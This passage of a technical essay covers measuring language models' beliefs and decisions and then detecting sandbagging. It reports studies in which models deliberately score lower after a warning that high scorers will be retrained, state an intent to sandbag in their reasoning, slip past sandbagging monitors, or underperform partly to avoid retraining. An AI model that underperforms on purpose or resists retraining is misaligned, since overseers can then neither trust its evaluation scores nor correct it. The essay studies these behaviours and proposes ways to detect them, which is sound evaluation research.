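In the first row, the stated probability is slightly wrong but would have led to the right verdict. In the last row, the verdict is better than the stated probability implies, probably because the model relied on a different belief when it chose.

Sun's team gave models a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features each, and asked about a new case. The chance of a positive outcome depended only on how many features were present, so the researchers knew the correct probability. The models stated a probability in one set of conversations and made decisions at nine thresholds in another. Several models that reasoned first, including GPT-5.5, made no errors when the table included at most one feature. The results with five features appear below, as shares of the largest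 possible regret.

| Model | Total regret | Belief loss | Optimisation residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.016 | 0.026 | −0.010 |
| Llama 4 Scout, with reasoning | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, no reasoning | 0.093 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Reasoning removed most of GPT-5.5's residual but left its belief loss about the same. For models that reason, most of the remaining regret came from their beliefs.

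Both labels need care because the residual includes any gap between the belief a model states and the belief it acts on. To separate that gap from real difficulty in choosing, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probability and asked only for the action. With reasoning, it reliably chose the best action, so its residual in the main test probably came from holding different beliefs in different conversations. Without reasoning, its choices matched the supplied probability only 87% to 90% of the time.

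The belief loss includes any difference between the model's assumptions and the researchers'. The prompts didn't tell the models that only the number of features mattered, so a sensible reader might have looked for past cases with exactly the same features as the new one. When Sun and colleagues scored the same answers against the frequencies in those exact matches, average regret fell by 18% with three features and by 25% with five. Some of the apparent errors in inference therefore came from a different assumption about how the data arose.

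Yamin and colleagues found much larger action errors in small models. They turned 200 rows from 20 public datasets into short descriptions, then varied the penalties for errors and the wording of the decision while holding the evidence fixed. Each model gave a probability and an action in the same reply. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted their stated probabilities. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut this to 5% to 8% for the three most coherent models, while the others still erred on 15% to 50% of items.

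The team then fine-tuned each model on its own earlier probabilities, paired with the actions those probabilities implied. After being trained to reason through the payoffs, three of the models misapplied them on fewer than 2% of items with familiar wordings. The improvement carried over more easily to new subject areas than to new payoff formats. On some unfamiliar formats, three of the reasoning-trained models did worse than before training.

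More accurate beliefs don't always lead to much better decisions. Sun's team trained Qwen3-8B to state accurate probabilities of hail, which lowered its belief loss by 0.125. Total regret fell by only 0.024 when the model made its decisions in separate conversations, but by 0.111 when it decided in the same conversation, with its stated probability in view. Training on decisions alone cut regret by 0.184 in separate conversations but hardly improved the stated probabilities. A team that sees the reviewer's probabilities improve under a new context should therefore still check the reviewer's verdicts.

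### Matching explanations to tests

The choice tables show that the reviewer blocks fewer faulty changes and fewer sound ones under C than under B, as it would if it now required stronger evidence before blocking. In the earlier example, its two blocking rates moved closer together under neutral padding, which suggests lost information or careless verdicts. Further tests can narrow down the cause.

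| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distortion of beliefs | Recalibrate the stated probabilities under each context | The longer text is then at least as good at every threshold |
| Saved effort | Multiply all payoffs by ten; separately, require the same checks under both contexts | The drop shrinks in both tests |
| Changed payoffs | Ask for probabilities, and for verdicts at several cost ratios | The probabilities stay accurate, but the verdict switches at a different probability |
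| Changed prior | Repeat the share of faulty changes after the added text | The stated odds had moved by a similar factor on every change, and now move back |
| Action doesn't follow from belief | Supply the probability and the costs, and ask only for the action | The model still often picks the worse action |
| Evidence not extracted | Have the model copy out the evidence, then decide from the copy | The drop disappears |

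Any sentence that repeats the prior or the payoffs should also appear in the shorter prompt. Otherwise, its effect will be mixed with the effect being tested. Several explanations can also be true at once. A discussion might both distract the reviewer and raise its threshold for blocking, and then each remedy will recover only part of the loss.

Giving a model a probability can itself cause errors. Chu and Huang gave their models the exact probabilities in some scenarios and compared decisions made after identical histories. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. An experimenter who counted only the corrections would conclude that faulty beliefs had caused most of the errors, but each model's net gain was one correct decision.

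### Whether there is anything stable to recover

All of this assumes that the reviewer gets definite information from a context, which its choices then reflect well or badly. A sceptic could object that a language model gets no such information. On this view, it gives whatever answer suits the wording of each question, and the experiment someone fits to its choices is an artefact of the questions asked.

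The objection is a serious one for weak models. Someone who holds a single belief about a case should act at every threshold below that belief and at none above it, so their decisions should switch once. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched once in every instance. Without reasoning, it did so in 82% to 90% of instances, depending on the number of features, and Qwen 3.6 did so in only about 45% with three or five features.

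For strong models there is good evidence on the other side. Smolin and Wilder predicted the most capable models' answers using a single number per case, and these numbers put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Using two numbers per case, or a more flexible link between the number and the answers, did not detectably improve the predictions. The predictions for these models also stayed accurate for wordings and subject areas not included in the fitting, which should not have happened if the models merely suited their answers to each wording. But each case came with one fixed text, so the result doesn't show that a model's beliefs respond sensibly when the text gets longer.

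The objection also wrongly equates variation between conversations with instability. Suppose the reviewer puts the probability of a fault in the same change at 0.6 in half its conversations and at 0.8 in the other half, because its reasoning takes different routes. If it does so at every cost ratio, a single experiment with a partly random signal still describes the context. But if it reaches 0.6 when the errors are equally bad and 0.8 when missed faults are worse, its information depends on the payoffs, and no single experiment describes the context.

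To tell these cases apart, Yamin and colleagues compare the probability a model states alongside a decision with the average of five it stated before seeing any payoffs. Chance alone produces an average gap of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{5}},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation of repeated answers with the payoffs shown and $\sigma_0$ the standard deviation without them. If both are 0.10, an average gap of 0.09 is only noise. After allowing for noise, showing the payoffs moved the small models' direct answers by 0.16 to 0.24. A shift of that size is enough to reverse many verdicts, and it is evidence against fixed information in those models. Fine-tuning reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.12.

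If a model's beliefs change with the payoffs, a team using the model has to compare contexts under the payoffs that will apply in practice, and repeat the comparison if those payoffs change.

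## Detecting sandbagging when more information lowers performance

A prompt can contain information about the task and about what will happen if the model does well. For the invented code reviewer, a test log is information about the task. A note saying that the developers will retrain any reviewer that gets more than 60% of its verdicts right is information about consequences. Like any instruction, the note is the same for faulty and sound changes, so a reader who wants a high score can ignore it. If the reviewer does worse after reading the note, it may have lost track of the evidence in a longer prompt, or it may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a task it can do.

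*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from failure due to lack of ability and from refusal on safety grounds. It also distinguishes underperformance that developers induce in order to study it from underperformance that arises from the model's own learned objectives. Much of the published evidence concerns the induced kind.

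### Lower scores after a warning

In 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research, then told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model did worse with this information than without it, and that the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The prompts strongly encouraged this behaviour. Apollo's summary of its studies, *Scheming research*, describes several of the six models as scheming "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal".

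*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) set the limit much lower. Before each school maths question, Mistral Large read developers' notes about an upcoming test. In the notes, the developers warned that if it scored above 5% on arithmetic, they would not deploy it and would train it to forget arithmetic and related fields. In the control condition, they warned that they would not deploy it if it scored too *poorly*. This is a good control because it keeps the threat much the same and changes only which scores trigger it.

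*Propensities Please* (2026) compares a plain request with one that begins with a warning that the model has answered 10 questions correctly so far, and that any model that answers more than 10 correctly will lose its ability to sabotage research. The paper cautions that sandbagging is harder to detect than other misbehaviour because one has to measure it against the model's true ability, which may be unknown.

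Sandbagging also depends on the kind of task. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), prompts designed to make models more aware of being evaluated increased underperformance, but not when the task was to write code. On those tasks, the models stated in their reasoning that they intended to sandbag, then wrote correct programs. The code reviewer only has to answer "block" or "merge", which is closer to answering a multiple-choice question than to writing a program, so this result gives little reason to expect that it won't sandbag.

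### Reports on models from 2026

Recent OpenAI models have done well on Apollo's tests. GPT-5.5 was the first of them not to sandbag on any task in one set, and it answered every question correctly in a question-and-answer test, both with and without an incentive to fail. According to OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy also did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly.

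A different Apollo test of sandbagging is harder to interpret because in about 70% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test was for. When a model misunderstands a test's purpose, a good score is weak evidence of how it would behave if it understood.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can strategically underperform when prompted to do so. Even monitors built to look for sandbagging, which are other models that read a model's reasoning and actions, miss it. OpenAI adds that it would be difficult to tell conclusively from the actions alone whether poor performance was intentional. Reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. When users asked for reasoning in a certain form, such as without particular words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

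The same card reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being prompted. Apollo tested Astra for three days. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore doesn't regard low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra's aims.

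Anthropic used a model to check 1,000 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz doubts that a model hiding its abilities would keep saying so in its visible reasoning. The results for Astra partly support his doubt.

These results show no sign that GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol lowers its scores in response to an incentive, but there is good evidence that Astra could hide underperformance if it tried. A test that doesn't rely on a model's account of itself would be useful.

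### Accuracy and informativeness

A choice table offers one such test, because it contains two measures that usually move together. Let $a_\theta$ be the right action in state $\theta$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_\theta\mu(\theta)P(a_\theta\mid\theta),\qquad \text{informativeness}=\sum_a\max_\theta\mu(\theta)P(a\mid\theta),$$

where $\mu$ is the prior. Accuracy is how often the model is right. Informativeness is how often somebody could name the true state after seeing only the model's action, once they had learned what each action usually indicates.

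Suppose the reviewer blocks 15% of faulty changes and 85% of sound ones when its prompt includes a consequence note. If half of all changes are faulty, its decisions are right 15% of the time, but reversing every decision would make them right 85% of the time. Blackwell's order does not depend on what the signals are called, so this table of block rates ranks equal to one with 85% of faulty changes and 15% of sound ones blocked. To produce either table, the reviewer must have extracted at least as much information about whether changes are faulty as the table contains.

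The table also fails NIAS badly. The reviewer earns 0.075 from the changes it blocks and would earn 0.425 by merging them. If wrong verdicts earned the points instead, the table would pass by the same margin. The choices therefore fit a reviewer that uses the evidence well but aims for the wrong verdict. A model's score, like its stated probabilities, can leave out knowledge that its choices reveal, including its errors.

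This shows that the reviewer has the knowledge, but not why it avoids the right answer. It might have misread the question. If the prompt asks for 1 or 0 and the reviewer takes 1 to mean "safe to merge" when it means "block", the table will look the same. A few dozen pilot runs that use the words "block" and "merge" and ask for a one-sentence reason should expose such a mistake. It would also help to know whether the verdicts reverse only when the note is present.

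### Scoring below chance

Clinicians who suspect that a patient is faking an impairment sometimes use the same reasoning. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Below-Chance Blindness* that on a forced-choice test, a person who really can't answer will score at chance. Someone who scores well below chance must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

Take 200 questions with four options each. Guessing gives 50 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of

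$$\sqrt{200\times0.25\times0.75}\approx6.1.$$

A model that gets only 24 right is 26 answers below the average for guessing, or about 4.2 standard deviations. A guesser would score that low about 4 times in a million. If the model avoided the right answer whenever it knew it and guessed otherwise, it would be right on 25% of the questions it didn't know. To score 12% overall, it would have to know the answers to about 52% of the questions.

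This calculation assumes that the experimenter puts the right answer in a random position for each question. Otherwise, a model that always chose A could score 12% because A was right 12% of the time. With random positions, any strategy that ignores the content of the options scores 25% on average.

A low score can also come from an honest mistake. Questions that invite a popular misconception can repeatedly draw a model to the same wrong option. The experimenter therefore needs the model's score on the same questions without the consequence note. If the model scores 80% without the note and 12% with it, a misconception can't explain the drop.

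Four options also make the hidden knowledge harder to recover, so two-option questions are better for this purpose. With two options, a model that is right 12% of the time is as useful as one that is right 88% of the time, because its answers can be reversed. With four options, someone who rules out the 12% model's answer and guesses among the other three will be right only 29% of the time, unless the wrong answers follow a pattern.

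According to Cacioli, a score below chance is strong evidence of faking, but such scores are rare even among people who are faking, so clinicians combine several tests.

### Sandbagging that looks like confusion

A reviewer can deliberately lower its score without giving the wrong verdict every time. The table compares a reviewer that is right 85% of the time with several invented reviewers that have the same information.

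| Behaviour | Faulty: block | Sound: block | Accuracy | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best verdict | 0.85 | 0.15 | 85% | 85% |
| Always gives the opposite verdict | 0.15 | 0.85 | 15% | 85% |
| Gives the opposite verdict on a random 30% of changes | 0.64 | 0.36 | 64% | 64% |
| Flips a coin on a random 60% of changes | 0.64 | 0.36 | 64% | 64% |

The last two rows are identical, and a reviewer that a long prompt had confused on 60% of changes would produce the same table. Random answers lower both accuracy and informativeness, because adding noise is a garbling. With two equally common states and errors spread evenly between them, the two measures diverge only when accuracy falls below 50%. The table therefore can't reveal a reviewer that deliberately lowers its accuracy by a modest amount.

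The pattern of errors might still reveal sandbagging. A confused reviewer would probably make more mistakes on difficult changes, while one that chose its errors at random would also misjudge some changes that it otherwise always gets right. The experimenter could check this by sorting the changes by how often the reviewer judges them correctly without the note. But a reviewer could also deliberately fail mainly on difficult changes.

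### A four-cell design

The experimenter can't distinguish sandbagging from confusion using the table alone, so the prompt has to be varied. One design independently varies whether the reviewer gets information about the task (here, the test log) and information about consequences (here, the note about retraining). When the note is absent, a neutral text of the same length replaces it, such as a note about the developers' meeting schedule. The payoffs in the instruction and the changes the reviewer sees are the same in all four combinations.

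Suppose the reviewer aims to stay just below the 60% at which the developers would retrain it. Its accuracy might be as follows.

| | Neutral text | Consequence note |
|---|---|---|
| Change alone | 70% | 58% |
| Change and test log | 85% | 58% |

The note lowers accuracy by 12 points without the log and by 27 points with it, so the log increases the note's effect by 15 points. If each cell uses an independent sample of 200 changes per state, and each change is reviewed once, the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points. Using the same changes in every cell would usually reduce the standard error.

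A reviewer that always gave the opposite verdict after the note would score 30% with the change alone and 15% with the log. The extra information in the log would lower its accuracy but raise its informativeness from 70% to 85%, a combination that distraction doesn't predict.

| Explanation | Effect of the note, compared with neutral text | Effect of the log when the note is present | Informativeness |
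|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | None, if the note is no more distracting | About the same as with neutral text | Falls with accuracy |
| Saved effort | None, or a drop to what the reviewer can do without effort | Can lower accuracy, as it also can with neutral text | Falls with accuracy |
| Sandbagging | A drop, usually larger with the log | Little gain, or a loss | May stay high while accuracy falls |

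In the saved-effort explanation covered earlier, a model given a useful hint stops checking for itself. The note could itself reduce effort by making a good score seem less worthwhile, and it isn't clear whether that is sandbagging. Counting the reviewer's steps would at least show that it did less work.

A useful fifth condition is a note saying that the developers will retrain reviewers with *low* scores, like the control for Mistral Large. This helps show whether the reviewer is avoiding high scores or reacting to any talk of retraining. If accuracy drops just as much with the reversed note, the alarming subject is probably distracting the reviewer.

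Nobody appears to have run this full design on a language model. The design also can't detect a reviewer that sandbags in every cell, as one might if it treats any list of code changes with fixed answers as a test.

### Below-chance tests on small models

Cacioli tested whether models score below chance when told to underperform. The three models had between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters and answered 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%. Cacioli told the models that they were being evaluated and should deliberately underperform, like a much weaker model.

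None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below it. The lowest was Llama-3-8B in law, at 15.6%. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini largely ignored the instruction and gave the same answer as before to more than 60% of the questions in every subject. Llama complied, but mostly by choosing options E and F more often. On physics questions where the right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points after it was told to do badly.

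A more specific instruction had a much stronger effect on two of the models. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy in economics fell from 54.6% to 2.4%, and Phi's accuracy in psychology fell from 62.6% to 3.0%. Cacioli writes that the two models' results would survive the study's correction for multiple tests, but with about 167 questions per subject, only four of the eight results do. Those four still show that both models can recognise right answers and avoid them, although an instruction to underperform didn't lead them to do so.

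The questions in that study had a fixed option order, so the wrong answers at E and F may have been unusually tempting. Cacioli's follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), rotated each question's options by a random number of places. Llama's accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7% when it was instructed to sandbag. It chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% with the new one, although the content at E had changed. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

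The study's main test, fixed in advance, gave a less clear result, which Cacioli reports as ambiguous. The test required Llama to give the same letter after the rotation for more than half of the questions, but it did so for only 37.3%. It followed the content to its new position for 19.7% and did neither for the rest. Llama's accuracy at E also shows that it did not choose by position alone and that some of its knowledge still affected its answers. If it had ignored the content, it would have been right about 50% of the time when the correct answer was at E, because it chose E about that often overall.

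A sudden preference for certain positions could therefore be a useful warning sign, and it is easy to check if the experimenter already balances labels and option order. But only one model showed it, and Qwen and Phi again barely complied, with drops of 1.3 and 2.5 points. Cacioli warns that other stressful prompts might produce the same preference in a model that isn't sandbagging, and that a more capable model might choose its wrong answers by content rather than position. A score that stays at or above chance is even weaker evidence that a model isn't sandbagging, since Llama lost 16 points without falling below chance.

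### The auditing games

A detection method is easier to judge when somebody else knows which models are underperforming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up such a test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team produced five models, two of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a particular cue. The other three were benign, though some had odd behaviors, such as switching languages. A blue team had to identify which models were trained to underperform.

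In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, with a limit of 160 person-hours. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three benign models of sandbagging and said it was confident that one of the two sandbagging models was the only one fit for deployment. In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five correctly.

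Models built to conceal underperformance can defeat tests based on behaviour, which would include the comparison of accuracy and informativeness. If a model gives the same answers as a weaker model, their choice tables are also the same, so the table cannot show that the first model knows more.

Training worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single correct example from the same kind of test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but examples from other kinds of test did not. Training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

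An experimenter with training access could combine this method with the four cells by training a copy of the code reviewer on a few correct reviews and testing it again in every cell. If accuracy rises by the same amount in all four, the training probably taught the reviewer something. If accuracy rises mainly in the cells with the note, the reviewer was probably holding back there. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the training might also teach the reviewer to ignore such notes.

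The games involved ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team, which is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also point out that sandbagging trained in this way may differ from sandbagging that arises from a model's own aims. A model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch, or it might resist the training.

### Whether instructed underperformance shows intent

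Summerfield and colleagues, who like many of Taylor's team work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that researchers have claimed too much. In the study that introduced the term "sandbagging", the prompt told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the model did so. This could simply show that models tend to follow instructions, which is much less worrying. The critics distinguish a *capability*, what a model can do when asked, from a *propensity*, what it tends to do unasked. By that distinction, the finding that Astra can underperform undetected when prompted is about capability.

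The critics extend the objection to tests that don't ask for wrong answers. Many scenarios give a model a goal and then supply information suggesting that it should act differently. Deciding whether following the suggestion counts as scheming or obedience requires a theory of how the model weighs the two, which researchers rarely state. For example, a model told that high scorers will lose their abilities might take this as a hint that the experimenter wants a low score. The critics also complain that definitions are often loose. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* supports this complaint, since a stricter definition of deception lowered the measured rate of covert action in one coding test from 57% to 2.1%.

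One reply is that intent doesn't matter for some purposes. If a safety decision depends on a score, and a sentence in the prompt can lower that score without removing the ability, the score is misleading whether the model was scheming or obeying. This is a good reply for evaluation, but it doesn't support any claim about how often models would underperform without being led to do so.

The other reply comes from experiments that varied these scenarios for o3, an older OpenAI model. The researchers concluded that neither following instructions nor trying to satisfy an imagined grader fully explained its sandbagging. The model seemed to sandbag partly to avoid the consequences described in the scenario. This is evidence that sandbagging in one model involved more than obedience, although the consequences were still written into the scenarios.

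The four-cell design can help with this dispute too. An experimenter could replace the note about retraining with one saying that a high score will change the colour of the reviewer's report. If the reviewer underperforms just as much, it is probably treating any mention of high scores as a hint. If it underperforms only when the note mentions retraining, obedience becomes a less plausible explanation, though the reviewer may still be imitating familiar stories about an AI that wants to survive.

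A team that only needs to choose a context can do so before knowing why the model performs worse. For example, the developer discussion in source C might contain a remark about replacing the reviewer if it blocks too many changes. If the reviewer's accuracy recovers both when the team removes the remark and when it replaces the remark with neutral text of the same length, the team can leave out the remark and keep the rest of the discussion.
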